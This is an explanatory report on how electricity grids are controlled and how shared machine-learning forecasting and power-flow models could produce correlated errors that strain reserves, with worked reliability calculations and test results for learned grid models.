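# Automated control of electricity grids and the risk of correlated AI failures in critical infrastructure

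## How an electricity grid is kept running, and what a correlated failure is

An electricity grid is the network of power plants, lines and transformers that delivers electricity to homes and businesses. Large generators, high-voltage lines and the control centres that direct them form the bulk power system, and local distribution networks take power from it at lower voltage. Grid operators are organisations that balance supply and demand or direct the flow of power in an area. They have relied on automatic controls and computers for decades and are now adding machine learning. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator, covers both more accurate forecasts and software that gives control-room staff real-time recommendations.

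If many operators start using the same model, or models from the same supplier, one flaw could appear in many control rooms at once. The danger would depend on how well a grid could handle that failure, and grids handle some kinds of failure far better than others.

### Supply, demand, frequency and voltage

A grid stores very little of the electricity it carries, so although batteries are spreading, generators still have to produce most power at the moment customers use it. Power spreads over every available path, and operators can't simply direct it along a chosen one. When one line goes out of service, the others immediately pick up its load.

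North America has four large grids, which engineers call interconnections. The *Reliability Primer* (2024), by staff of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the US regulator, describes each one as essentially a single large machine. Its generators spin in step and produce alternating current at a frequency of 60 cycles a second, or 60 hertz (50 in Europe). When customers draw more power than the generators supply, the shortfall comes out of the energy stored in the spinning turbines, so they slow down and the frequency falls. A surplus speeds them up and raises the frequency. Frequency is therefore a running measure of the balance between supply and demand. It is practically the same everywhere on an interconnection, so the sudden loss of a large generator in Kentucky can cause a dip from Miami to Toronto.

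Large swings in frequency can damage turbine blades, and power plants disconnect to avoid damage if the frequency falls too low. To prevent that, automatic relays in North America start cutting off blocks of customers before the frequency falls to 59 hertz. This is called load shedding, and it deliberately causes a small blackout to avoid a large one.

Voltage is roughly the electrical pressure at a given point. It is more local than frequency, so one area can have a dangerous voltage while the grid's frequency is normal. Voltage depends on reactive power, the part of the flow that sustains electric and magnetic fields in lines and motors without doing useful work. Reactive power does not travel far, so each area needs its own sources. If an area has too little, its voltage sags and in extreme cases collapses. Too much raises the voltage until current can arc across insulation.

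### Five layers of control

The fastest layer is meant to contain damage. When lightning or a tree causes a short circuit, a protective relay measures the current and voltage at its own location, compares them with settings that engineers chose beforehand, and signals a circuit breaker to open. Most modern relays need about 5 milliseconds to do this (Dagle and Schoenwald, 2021, *Electricity Transmission System Research and Development*), which is too fast for a person to take part. If the fault persists, backup relays act after a short delay, but they usually disconnect a larger piece of the grid.

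The generators then respond automatically, within seconds. Each participating plant has a governor, a device that measures shaft speed and adjusts the steam or water driving the turbine, much as cruise control adjusts a car's throttle. The adjustment is proportional to the change in speed, and engineers call the proportion droop. At a typical droop of 5 per cent, a fall of 0.1 hertz makes a 600-megawatt unit add about 20 megawatts. Because every governor follows a rule of this kind, thousands of machines can share the work of replacing a lost plant's output without communicating. They halt the fall in frequency but do not bring it back to 60 hertz.

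That job belongs to automatic generation control, software in the control centre that works over seconds to minutes. NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021) sets out the calculation. (NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, writes the continent's reliability standards.) The software collects the frequency and the power flowing over the lines to neighbouring areas, typically every two to six seconds, and computes the area control error. Leaving out small corrections for meters and clocks:

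area control error = (actual net export − scheduled net export) − 10 × B × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

B, the frequency bias, is a negative number that sets how much the area should adjust its exchange with the interconnection when frequency deviates from its scheduled value. In NERC's example, an area with a bias of −50 megawatts per 0.1 hertz has bought 300 megawatts but is drawing 310, while frequency is 60.01 hertz. The first term is −10, and subtracting the second term, −5, leaves an error of −5 megawatts. The area should therefore generate 5 megawatts more, even though frequency is slightly high. The software then sends raise or lower signals to selected plants. Operators watch the error and can make further adjustments by hand. *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021) lists the ability to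 take manual control among the conditions a new tool must meet before control-room staff will accept it.

Dispatch software runs about every five minutes. It uses expected demand, generators' costs or offers, and the network's limits to find the cheapest workable combination of outputs, then sets a target in megawatts for each plant. PJM, which operates the grid in a large part of the eastern United States, sends these targets every five minutes, and a generator that ignores them can lose money. People supervise the process, and when a plant breaks down, PJM's dispatchers call on other plants to fill the gap.

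Scheduling is the slowest of the five layers and takes place 12 to 36 hours ahead, according to Caltech (2025) lecture slides. Large plants are slow and expensive to start, so operators must choose the day before which ones will run. Software again does the optimisation, using forecasts of demand, wind and sunshine along with the generators' offers to list which units to switch on, with some capacity left spare. Staff set the reserve requirements and can order extra plants to run if they distrust the forecast. Dispatch corrects the schedule during the day, but only with the plants available. A gas turbine may start within minutes, but a steam plant may need several hours, so a large enough forecasting error can leave the operator without enough plants that can start in time.

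Dagle and Schoenwald observe that most controls are either fast devices that respond only to local measurements or slow wide-area systems that involve people. One exception is a remedial action scheme, which cuts generation at one end of a long transmission path and demand at the other within moments of a fault, but engineers have to work out the response in advance. Because the fast controls work locally, plants that lost all communication with the control centre would carry on at their last settings and their governors would still share out changes in load, though the risk would grow the longer the outage lasted. The machine learning described in ERCOT's paper is mainly in the slow layers, so a bad forecast would not by itself stop a relay or a governor from working.

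### Preparing for the next failure

Operators also have to know whether the grid could withstand problems that have not happened yet. They work from readings sent by remote equipment, most of which are a few seconds old and some of which are missing or wrong. A program called the state estimator turns these readings into one consistent estimate of voltages and power flows. The usual method finds the grid state that best fits all the readings, giving more weight to the more accurate meters, and it can fill in a value where a meter has failed.

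Contingency analysis starts from that estimated state. A contingency is the unplanned loss of a piece of equipment, such as a generator or a line. The software removes one element at a time from a simulated grid, recalculates the flows, and flags any case in which something else would overload or voltage would go outside its limits. Operators then decide what to change. The two programs are not independent, because an error in the estimated state carries through to the flagged cases.

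Under the N-1 criterion, a grid must stay within its limits after the loss of any single major element. Suppose two parallel lines feed a city and each can carry 1,000 megawatts. The operator holds the total flow near 1,000 megawatts, normally leaving about half the capacity unused, because if either line were lost, the other would have to carry the whole flow.

After a contingency uses up this protection, FERC generally gives operators no more than 30 minutes to return the system to normal limits and make it able to survive the next-worst single loss. In most areas, operators also guard against some combinations of two or three losses (N-2 or N-3), for example around a big city or where several lines share the same towers.

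Operators apply the same thinking to supply by holding reserves, which are generating capacity, storage or flexible demand kept ready to cover a forecast error or a sudden loss. Some reserves are already running below full output and can respond in seconds, while others need minutes to start. An isolated utility would need its own standby capacity as large as its biggest generating unit to withstand the loss of that unit. Most utilities avoid that expense by connecting to their neighbours.

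### Who runs a grid, and how neighbours help

Many organizations share control of the North American system. About 101 balancing authorities in the United States each match generation to demand within a defined area, and about 174 transmission operators look after local networks of high-voltage lines. Reliability coordinators rank above both, with a wide-area view and the highest authority in an emergency. There are thirteen in the eastern interconnection, two in the western and one in Texas. The equivalent bodies in Europe are the transmission system operators, whose association, ENTSO-E, has 40 members in 36 countries (ENTSO-E, 2026).

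When a plant fails in one area, governors throughout the interconnection respond automatically, and power flows in from neighbouring areas over the connecting lines. The bias term in the area control error keeps the neighbours' control software from withdrawing that support too early. After the first minutes, help depends on agreements. The affected area can buy power or draw on a reserve sharing group, in which several balancing authorities pool their spare capacity. NERC's *Frequency Response Standard Background Document* (2012) treats such a group as an alternative to a single balancing authority for correcting an imbalance.

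All of this depends on the neighbours having spare capacity. The connecting lines can also spread a failure, as they did in August 2003, when a blackout that began in Ohio moved through eastern Canada and into New York and New England.

### One cause or a chain

Equipment failures can cluster for two reasons. In a common-cause failure, a single cause makes several components fail together. On 13 July 1977, lightning tripped two 345-kilovolt lines that shared a tower north of New York City. Neither line's failure caused the other's. The city lost the electricity it imported over those lines, its own plants could not meet demand, and nine million people lost power, some for as long as 26 hours.

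In a cascading failure, each failure shifts stress onto other components and makes further failures more likely. The northeastern blackout of 9 November 1965 started when one relay with the wrong settings disconnected a heavily loaded line in Ontario. Other heavily loaded lines then disconnected, and a surge of power overwhelmed the transmission system in western New York. Generators then shut down, as designed, because they could not deliver their output. The cascade cut off power to 30 million people. It spread because each loss pushed power onto the remaining equipment, even though the lines and generators had no defect in common.

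The two mechanisms need different remedies. Putting the lines on separate towers would have helped in 1977, while spare capacity or a well-placed break in the network can stop a cascade. Each mechanism can also make the other worse, as happened in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025.

Many renewable plants in Spain were operating at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. Many also had protection settings that departed from the requirements or did not suit the system's needs. These shared weaknesses had no effect until the voltage rose. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) records what followed. At 12:32:57 the grid lost 355 megawatts of generation around Granada. Another 727 megawatts disconnected in Badajoz at 12:33:16, and 928 megawatts across five provinces a second later. Each plant that disconnected stopped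 absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage further and caused more plants to disconnect. Equipment that could have absorbed the excess reactive power was available, but staff had to switch it by hand, and at 12:32 only about 58 per cent of its capacity was connected. Automatic load shedding operated but did not help, because the underlying problem was excessive voltage. By 12:33:21 the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had also disconnected. Spain and Portugal lost all their demand, 25,638 and 5,900 megawatts respectively, according to the trade publication Digital Substation.

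The panel found no single root cause. Oscillations earlier in the day and ineffective voltage control at conventional plants also contributed. The control rules at fault were fixed settings and involved no learning, but the case still shows the danger of many separately owned machines responding to the same conditions in the same unhelpful way.

### What a shared model could change

The N-1 criterion requires a grid to be ready for one major loss and allows half an hour to prepare for the next, which is sensible if such losses mostly come one at a time. Suppose, for illustration, that two components each fail, on average, in one half-hour out of 10,000. If the failures are independent, both will occur in the same half-hour about once in 5,700 years. But if a tenth of each component's failures come from a cause that strikes both, the double failure will occur about once in six years, even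 though each component is as reliable as before.

Planners know this, so they make special provision for lines on a common tower. A shared tower is easy to see on a map, but it is harder to see that a dozen operators have bought the same forecasting model, perhaps through different vendors. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes the general point, without specific reference to grids, that failures may become correlated if essential institutions depend on shared models. The relevant quantity for models is correlated error, the tendency of two or more of them to be wrong at the same time or in the same direction.

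A model's error is usually less dangerous than a lost power line, because most forecast errors are small, reserves exist partly to absorb them, and a mistake in the day-ahead schedule often becomes visible hours before it matters. But when an error strikes neighbouring operators together, they all find themselves short at the same moment and can't give each other the help they were counting on. Reserves that are ample for one area's mistake may be too small to cover all of them at once. The central question about AI in grid operation is whether a shared model could in practice produce errors large and simultaneous enough to overwhelm a grid built to survive one major failure at a time.

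## Machine-learning forecasts of demand, wind and sunshine

Forecasting is the most established use of machine learning in grid operation. Operators can easily end up with the same forecasting model, because they all need the same kind of prediction and one supplier can sell to many of them. Forecast errors in neighbouring areas already tend to coincide because the areas share the same weather. A shared model could make these errors coincide more often, but it could also make every forecast more accurate, so its effect on the grid depends on which change is larger.

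### From a weather forecast to a running plant

A demand forecast starts with the weather, because heating and air conditioning cause many of the large swings in demand. The operator gives a trained model the predicted temperature, humidity, wind and cloud for each part of its territory, along with recent demand, the time of day and the calendar. The model then predicts demand for each coming hour. In Texas the forecast covers the next 168 hours, according to ERCOT's *Load Forecast*. Other models use predicted wind and sunshine to estimate the output of wind and solar plants. Subtracting that output from demand gives the net load, which the other plants, batteries and imports must supply.

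Small errors in weather forecasts can be expensive. At Santee Cooper, South Carolina's state-owned utility, a forecast that is off by one degree can throw off the estimate of power needed by about 100 megawatts, as Power Magazine's *NextEra, Santee Cooper Point to Real Dollar Savings From AI Deployments* reports. On the coldest days, buying the missing power at the last minute can cost $100,000 an hour.

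Operators use the forecast to decide which plants to start, sometimes several days ahead. PJM's *January Cold Weather Operations* (2026) describes one such decision. With a major winter storm approaching, PJM had to choose by 9 a.m. on Friday 23 January which gas plants would run until the following Tuesday morning. It expected demand of 147,347 megawatts that Tuesday, above the winter record of about 144,000. But the effective temperature, which allows for wind, was 6°F warmer than forecast the Thursday before, and demand during the storm and the cold that followed never rose above 140,049 megawatts. School and government closures also lowered demand. PJM usually can't foresee these because it publishes its day-ahead forecast by 1 p.m., and schools announce closures between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m. The error was on the safe side, since PJM had prepared for more demand than it got.

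Past forecast errors also determine how much reserve the operator holds. Automatic generation control moves regulation reserve up and down. ERCOT (2025) sets the basic upward requirement for this reserve at the 95th percentile of its net-load forecast errors from the same month of the previous two years.

ERCOT sets its slower reserves with a simulation, described in *Preview of ERCOT Recommendation regarding 2027 ERCOT Methodologies* (Mago, 2026). The program repeatedly draws random forecast errors and plant breakdowns, and counts some of the spare capacity that would probably be available anyway. It then adjusts the reserve for each hour of the day in each month until the chance of running short meets a set limit. ERCOT (2025) told its board that the 2026 version used the errors of forecasts made six hours and 30 minutes ahead.

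A mistake in this program lowered the reserve requirements for ERCOT's grid, which carries about 90 per cent of the Texas load, during the first seven months of 2026. Staff had processed and aligned the forecast errors wrongly, so the program assumed too little uncertainty. ERCOT's *Discrepancy from 2026 Ancillary Services Methodology* (2026) puts the reduction at about 3,700 megawatts in the average hour. The error caused no reliability problems, partly because new batteries had added spare capacity.

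McDonald and Reimers (2026), who work for the Texas market's independent monitor, argue in *IMM Commentary on the 2027 AS Methodology* that the simulation greatly exaggerates the risk. They point out that ERCOT never had to issue a Watch, its alert for low reserves, despite a severe winter storm and record summer demand. ERCOT has argued that spare capacity seen in the past may not be there when conditions are tight, and that Texas can't rely on synchronised neighbours. The monitor's evidence is fairly strong for ordinary conditions, but seven months without a Watch is too short a period to reveal much about a rare combination of failures.

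### Trees, neural networks and pre-trained models

Many demand forecasts use gradient-boosted trees. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the temperature is below 20°F or whether it is a weekday, and outputs a number. Boosting starts with one rough tree, fits a second to its errors, a third to the errors that remain, and so on, often for hundreds of trees. The forecast is the sum of the trees' outputs. According to *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (Walter, Cabezas and colleagues, 2024), PJM staff tried XGBoost, a popular program of this type, on the flows of power between PJM and its neighbours. It did exceptionally well on some of them, but PJM dropped the project because the team consisted of volunteers and nobody was free to maintain it.

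If the coldest hour in a standard tree's training data was 5°F, the tree has no question that separates 5°F from −10°F, so it forecasts the same demand at both temperatures. Actual demand keeps rising as the temperature falls. Two operators who trained separate tree models on the same mild winters could therefore both forecast too little demand in a record freeze.

A neural network passes its inputs through layers of weighted sums, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the error. One variety, the long short-term memory network, carries information forward from hour to hour. ERCOT's tools for forecasting battery charge and large flexible loads use one in some extreme weather conditions. For the main forecast, these tools use an ensemble, which averages the results of seven other methods, including several based on decision trees. Averaging cancels errors that differ between the methods,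 but it can't remove an error that all seven learned from the same data.

The newest option is the time-series foundation model, a large model trained on broad data that can be adapted to many forecasting tasks. Google's TimesFM and Amazon's Chronos were trained on huge collections of time series from many subjects and can forecast a new series with little or no further training. This would suit an operator without the staff to build and maintain its own model. But all operators that adopted the same model would start with the same weights, including any mistakes in them.

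Operators judge all these models with a few standard measures. Suppose a forecast misses by +100, −100, +100 and −500 megawatts in four successive hours. The mean absolute error, which is the average size of the misses regardless of sign, is 200 megawatts. The root-mean-square error, which is the square root of the average squared miss, is about 265 megawatts, because squaring gives more weight to the large miss. The plain average, or bias, is −100 megawatts, which means the forecast runs low. For demand, operators often give the mean absolute error as a percentage of actual demand. That doesn't work for solar power, which drops to zero every night, so engineers usually divide by plant capacity instead.

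A forecast that gives a range should also be checked for how often the outcome falls outside it. If the operator's upper estimate of demand is supposed to hold 95 per cent of the time, actual demand should exceed it in about one hour out of 20. A model can have a small average error and still fail this check, which matters because operators use the range to set reserves.

### How large the errors are

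PJM's demand forecasts have small average errors. The average hourly error was 1.60 per cent in July 2026 (Smoker and Kimmel 2026, *System Operations Report*) and 1.63 per cent in June (Smith and Kimmel 2026, *System Operations Report*). At the daily peak, the average error was 1.77 per cent in July and 2.09 per cent in June. But PJM missed the peak by more than 3 per cent on 15 of those 61 days, forecasting too little demand on eight and too much on seven. The largest miss, 7.47 per cent, came when the whole region was much cooler than expected. At a demand of 140,000 megawatts, a 3 per cent error is 4,200 megawatts, or the output of several large power plants.

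A monthly average can hide much larger forecast errors within the month. PJM's *System Operations Report* (2026) puts the average hourly error for January 2026 at 1.73 per cent, which looks ordinary. In the working week after the storm, the error was 3.89 per cent, according to Enverus, a company that sells its own forecasts to power traders.

In Texas, ERCOT (2026) aims to keep the mean absolute error of its day-ahead net-load forecast below 4,000 megawatts, about 4 per cent of its July 2026 peak. Woodfin (2026) told the board in *System Operations Update* that the forecast was meeting this target. Enverus reports that ERCOT's day-ahead error for demand alone was 1.86 per cent in September 2025 but reached 5.76 per cent on 29 October, when a sudden drop in temperature cut peak demand by more than 10,000 megawatts in a day. Enverus has an interest in making ERCOT's forecast look poor, but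 PJM's forecast shows the same pattern of small errors most of the time and much larger ones when the weather changes abruptly.

Wind and solar errors can add to the demand error. ERCOT's *Forecast Variability Report* (2026) rated the risk for the peak hours of 10 September as low for demand and medium for both wind and solar, but high for net load. Two medium errors of 2,500 megawatts each would total 5,000, above the 4,000-megawatt threshold for a high rating. As the sun set on 8 July 2026, PJM lost more than 1,000 megawatts of solar output earlier than forecast, and its dispatch software could not meet the full reserve requirement. Britain's National Energy System Operator addresses the problem with solar forecasts from Open Climate Fix, a non-profit whose neural network combines satellite images of cloud with weather predictions.

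Forecasts that are accurate on average don't guarantee a comfortable margin either. On the morning of 28 January 2026, as Woodfin describes, wind output in Texas fell while demand rose, and the batteries had started out less than half full. For more than two hours ERCOT could not meet several of its reserve requirements, and it had to order six extra plants to run.

### Weather models that learn from past weather

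Since weather causes so many of the large misses, better weather forecasts are an obvious remedy. Conventional weather models divide the atmosphere into boxes, and a supercomputer solves the physical equations for air, heat and moisture to calculate how conditions change from one moment to the next. An AI weather model learns from past weather how conditions change. In training, it predicts the state of the atmosphere a few hours ahead and adjusts its weights to reduce the error. To forecast ten days or more, it uses each prediction as the input for the next.

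The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which supplies forecasts to national weather services across Europe, put its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) into regular operation in February 2025. AIFS runs alongside the centre's physics-based model. ECMWF reported that AIFS beat the best physics-based models on many measures, by up to 20 per cent.

The utility Santee Cooper is adopting a Google model of this kind, WeatherNext 2. According to Google Cloud (2026), the model can generate hundreds of possible weather scenarios in under a minute and forecast up to 15 days ahead, so a utility gets a range of outcomes as well as a best guess. Utility Dive reports that Santee Cooper previously relied on traditional weather models. Google is also helping it build a custom version that accounts for two artificial lakes large enough to affect the local weather. Santee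 Cooper expects to save millions of dollars a year, but the custom version was not finished when it announced the deal in September 2026.

A Google executive, whose company competes with physics-based forecasts, told reporters that they do well for 24 to 48 hours and then lose accuracy significantly. That is harsh, since meteorologists find them useful for about a week. Better forecasts several days out would still help with decisions such as those due by PJM's Friday deadline for gas plants.

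Record-breaking weather is the main worry. *Numerical Models Outperform AI Weather Forecasts of Record-Breaking Extremes* (Zhang et al., 2025) compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with ECMWF's physics-based model on heat, cold and wind more extreme than any in the AI models' training data for the same place. The physics-based model was more accurate at nearly every forecast range. The AI models tended to forecast temperatures that were too low for record heat and too high for record cold, and the error grew with the margin by which the weather broke the record.

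A forecast that is too cool in a heatwave or too warm in a freeze leads a grid operator to underestimate demand when the grid has the least spare capacity. The three models tested are older than WeatherNext 2, which may do better. But until someone runs the same test on the newer models, operators have little reason to assume that those models' good average scores carry over to record-breaking weather.

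### Shared weather and shared models

Forecast errors can coincide because several operators face the same weather. If a cold front arrives half a day early, all of them may be short of power, even if each uses a different model. Micek (2026) reported for S&P Global that in January 2026 both PJM and its western neighbour MISO forecast record winter demand for the same few days. One mass of cold air was enough to explain both forecasts, without any shared software.

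ERCOT separates the sources of error with a "backcast", in which it runs its demand model again with the weather that actually occurred. Any error that remains comes from the demand model, and the rest of the original error is mostly due to the weather forecast. For a cold spell in December 2025, PJM's *Cold Weather Operations* (2026) similarly lists temperatures below the forecast and its modelling of demand in the season's first cold weather as separate problems.

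Testing whether a different weather model would have done better requires comparing forecasters who faced the same weather, because a backcast can't show this. In the last week of January 2026, PJM's error was 3.89 per cent, while Enverus reports its own as 1.83 per cent. If the figures are right, more than half of PJM's error that week was avoidable. This is a single week that a seller chose to advertise, and Enverus may have predicted closures better rather than temperatures. Still, the comparison suggests that some errors that look like bad luck with the weather come from the particular forecast used, and operators who shared that forecast would share the error.

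There are several places where forecasts that look separate have a common source:

- **Starting conditions.** A few large weather centres combine observations from satellites, balloons and ground stations into a picture of the current atmosphere. Most AI weather models start from one of these pictures, so a fault in it could pass into several forecasts.
- **Training data.** AIFS, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather all learned from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather since 1940. Weather that is rare in ERA5 is rare for all of them.
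- **Suppliers.** A forecast company can sell the same product to many operators, and two companies can build different products on one weather model. Joint projects could have a similar effect. The Open Power AI consortium, which has more than 250 members, lists extreme-weather forecasting for the grid among its uses, according to EPRI (2026), the power industry's research institute.
- **Recent history.** Between March and May 2020, pandemic restrictions cut PJM's weekday peak demand by 10.4 per cent on average, as Walter and colleagues note. A model trained on earlier years would have forecast too much demand wherever people stayed at home, whichever method it used.

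Some operators keep several models. ERCOT publishes the forecasts of all its demand models and marks the one in use. Having several models gives it an alternative when one is wrong, but if they all use the same weather forecast, an error in that forecast will affect them all. Different language models also make many of the same mistakes, for partly similar reasons.

### Ten areas and one reserve

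A simple calculation shows how much correlation matters. Suppose ten areas share a reserve of 3,000 megawatts. Each area's forecast error has a standard deviation of 600 megawatts, which is a measure of its typical size, and any two areas' errors have a correlation of r. At r = 0 the errors are unrelated, and at r = 1 they are identical. The variance of the total is the sum of ten individual variances and 90 terms for the pairs (each of the 45 pairs counts twice), so:

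standard deviation of the total = 600 × √(10 + 90r)

The last column of the table assumes that the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero.

| Correlation (r) | Standard deviation of the total | Chance that the shortfall exceeds 3,000 MW |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 1,900 MW | 6% |
| 0.5 | about 4,450 MW | 25% |
| 1 | 6,000 MW | 31% |

The individual forecasts are equally good in all three rows, but most of the errors cancel out at r = 0 and none do at r = 1. A real group of operators would hold more than 3,000 megawatts if it knew that its errors were correlated. The danger is that the group sets its reserve for one level of correlation and doesn't notice when the correlation rises. A rule like ERCOT's, which is based on the previous two years, would take time to reflect a change of model. ERCOT's reserves also cover only its own errors. That makes sense for an isolated grid, but operators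 who rely on their neighbours need to know how often they will all be short at once.

The calculation can also separate the effect of shared weather from that of a shared model. Suppose the weather forecast contributes 480 megawatts to each area's error and the demand model contributes 360. If these two errors are independent, they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which is again 600 megawatts. Suppose also that the weather errors have a correlation of 0.5 between areas because the areas are close together. If each area has its own demand model, with unrelated errors, the overall correlation is 0.32 and the total error has a standard deviation of about 3,740 megawatts. If all ten areas use one demand model that makes the same error everywhere, the correlation rises to 0.68 and the standard deviation to about 5,060 megawatts. Shared weather therefore roughly doubles the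 standard deviation compared with unrelated errors, and the shared model increases it by about another third.

### When a better shared model is worth it

Operators would adopt a shared model because it was more accurate, so its errors would be smaller as well as more alike. For ten areas, the total error falls only if

new error ÷ old error < √((1 + 9 × old r) ÷ (1 + 9 × new r))

where "error" means the standard deviation in each area. If a shared model raises the correlation from 0.32 to 0.68, it has to cut each area's error by at least 26 per cent to break even. If it raises the correlation from 0 to 0.5, the cut has to be 57 per cent. But if the correlation was already 0.5 and rises only to 0.6, a cut of 7 per cent is enough.

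Sharing a model therefore does the least harm where areas' errors are already similar. Neighbours' weather errors are closely correlated, so a better weather model can easily be worth sharing. Even half of the 20 per cent gain that ECMWF reported on its best measures would offset a modest rise in correlation. Errors in the demand model depend more on local customers and habits, so a single demand model for everyone would lose more of the cancellation between areas and need a larger gain in accuracy to compensate.

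These calculations assume that a model is equally reliable every day, which the tests on record weather give reason to doubt. Suppose a new shared model cuts the typical error from 600 to 400 megawatts in 99 hours out of 100. Even with a correlation of 0.68, the total error in those hours is smaller than before. In the remaining hour, during extreme cold or heat, the model forecasts 600 megawatts too little in every area. The mean absolute error over the year would still be about a third lower, so any operator using that measure would choose the new model. But for about 88 hours a year the ten areas would together be 6,000 megawatts short, twice their reserve, probably when nobody nearby had power to spare. Operators should therefore test a shared model separately on the most extreme days, and check the total error across areas as well as their own.

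They could also keep their local models and average them with the shared one. In the example with separate weather and demand errors, an equal blend of a shared demand model and ten equally accurate local ones cuts the total from 5,060 megawatts to about 4,030. That removes almost four-fifths of the increase that sharing caused, as long as the local models' errors are unrelated to the shared model's. The errors might be related in a record freeze, because local models that learned from the same mild winters could also forecast too little demand.

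## Learned models and AI agents in the control room

A forecasting model supplies one input to software that operators already know well. Researchers are also building models that would take over more of the work. Some calculate power flows in place of conventional software, some choose which lines to switch, and some run grid programs for an engineer who types a request in plain English. An error in one of these models could affect the grid more directly than a bad forecast.

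Decision-support software advises a person, who then acts, while closed-loop control acts on the grid without waiting for approval. Relays and automatic generation control have worked in closed loop for decades, but they follow fixed rules. Learned systems have so far been used mostly for decision support, and many have run only on simulated grids.

### Learned substitutes for power-flow software

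A power-flow calculation starts from the output of each generator and the demand at each bus (a point where lines, generators or customers connect). It finds the voltage at every bus and the flow on every line. Optimal power flow also searches for the cheapest generator outputs that keep the grid within its operating limits. Contingency analysis alone can require thousands of power-flow solutions.

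The usual method for power flow, Newton–Raphson, starts from a guess at the voltages and calculates the mismatch between the power entering and leaving each bus. It corrects the voltages and repeats until the mismatch is negligible. If it doesn't converge, it reports a failure. Optimal power flow takes longer and can slow down when the grid is under strain. *GridSFM* (Bhan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2,000-bus test grid modelled on Texas, where a standard solver needed 24 seconds at normal load and 83 seconds at a load less than 10 per cent higher.

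Engineers often save time with the DC approximation, which ignores losses and reactive power and treats every voltage as normal. The flow on a line then depends only on the difference in voltage angle between its two ends, meaning how far one bus's alternating voltage runs ahead of the other's. The whole grid reduces to one set of linear equations:

B × θ = p

Here p lists the net power entering the grid at each bus, θ lists the angles, and B holds the connection strengths. The approximation is very fast, but it can't reveal voltage problems because it assumes that voltages are normal.

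A learned substitute is meant to give the full answer at close to the speed of the approximation. Researchers solve many cases with conventional software and train a neural network to reproduce the solutions. Most use a graph neural network, which treats buses as nodes and lines as links. Each layer updates the numbers at each bus using those at neighbouring buses, so after several layers they reflect conditions some distance away. The layout of the grid is part of the input, so the same neural network can at least accept a grid that was not in its training data.

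*GENCO* (Puech, Mazzonelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of this kind from IBM, Hydro-Québec's research institute and several universities. After each layer, the model uses the standard physical equations to convert its latest voltage estimates into flows, calculates the mismatch at every bus and feeds it into the next layer. This resembles Newton–Raphson, except that the number of rounds is fixed and the last one can still leave a mismatch.

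GENCO belongs to GridFM, a collaboration to build a foundation model for electricity grids. *Foundation Models for the Electric Power Grid* (2024) set out the idea, with contributors from organisations including IBM, Hydro-Québec and the US Department of Energy. GridFM's training software can hide some of the values in a snapshot of the grid and train a neural network to fill them in. It penalises answers that break the power-balance equations, according to *gridfm-datakit-v1* (2025).

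On grids of 2,000 and 10,000 buses, the smallest version of GENCO ran 28 to 29 times as fast as Newton–Raphson and about half as fast as the DC approximation. On grids with fewer than about 500 buses, the gain was too small to matter, and Puech and colleagues recommend conventional software. For optimal power flow, a larger version was 81 times as fast as the conventional solver on 2,000 buses. The comparison is fairer than most because the conventional programs ran in parallel on a powerful processor, whereas earlier studies often restricted them to a single core.

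The models are accurate on grids they have trained on. With everything in service on a standard 118-bus test grid, GENCO's average mismatch was 0.28 per cent of the average power at a bus. With two elements out, it was 0.69 per cent. Puech and colleagues trained a model on a 2,000-bus grid with no more than two elements missing, then removed up to 20. The model stayed more accurate than the DC approximation throughout. Overloaded lines were very rare in its training data, but its average error was only 0.4 percentage points for lines carrying 100 to 110 per cent of their limit.

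Learned models do much worse on a grid they were not trained on. When Puech and colleagues applied models trained only on the 118-bus grid to two others, the average mismatch per bus rose from about 0.3 megavolt-amperes (a unit combining active and reactive power) to 49 on a 57-bus grid and 870 on a 500-bus grid, errors too large for the answers to be useful. Training on more grids helped, but not enough. A model trained on 100 small networks had an average error of 11.07 megawatts on the 118-bus grid, against 2.30 for the DC approximation. It beat the approximation only after further training, or fine-tuning, on 1,000 solved cases from that grid.

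GENCO can also work as a state estimator. When readings were sparse or faulty, it was more accurate than the conventional method on small test grids but less accurate on larger ones. It also returned an estimate every time, even when the conventional method found no solution, and in those cases its error was only about 10 per cent higher than usual. That is an advantage, but when a conventional estimator finds no solution, staff learn that something is wrong with the readings or the grid model. An operator who replaced it with GENCO would lose that warning.

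GridSFM, by researchers at Microsoft and several universities, handles only optimal power flow. Bhan and colleagues trained it on 54 grid layouts of 500 to 4,000 buses. The cost of its solutions was off by 2.45 per cent on average under new operating conditions on those grids. They could adapt it to an unfamiliar grid of up to 10,000 buses using 100 solved cases and less than 80 minutes on one graphics processor.

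An operator can also use GridSFM's answer as the starting guess for a conventional solver. Doing so cut the solver's work on the Texas test grid by a factor of about 7.5. This is the safest use of a learned model because the solver still checks the final answer against the equations, although a bad guess may waste time or stop the solver from finishing.

### New lines, heavy loads and unfamiliar grids

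*Generalization Testing of Grid Foundation Models for Power Flow* (Jolotia and Pareek, 2026) tested GENCO, GridSFM and a similar model called LUMINA outside their training conditions. The tests added lines, lengthened existing lines, raised the load and used new grids. The baseline was the DC approximation (DC in the table).

| Change | GENCO | LUMINA | GridSFM |
|---|---|---|---|
| New line | Error up to 20 times higher, still below DC | Error rises to DC's level | Generators near the line far exceed their reactive limits |
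| Longer lines | Worse than DC beyond about 5 times the length | Worse than DC from 4 times the length on a 2,000-bus grid | No worse than DC, but at 8 times the length 30% of answers lead to no power-flow solution |
| Load at the grid's limit | Error 100 to 1,000 times higher | Error 16 times DC's | Better than DC |
| Unfamiliar grid | Worse than DC | Up to 17 times DC's error | From near normal to 10 times DC's error |

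The GENCO results, except those in the last row, are for versions fine-tuned on the test grid. No model failed every test. GridSFM performed well under heavy load, probably because its training data included loads up to 20 per cent above normal. LUMINA's training data included loads only up to 1 per cent above normal.

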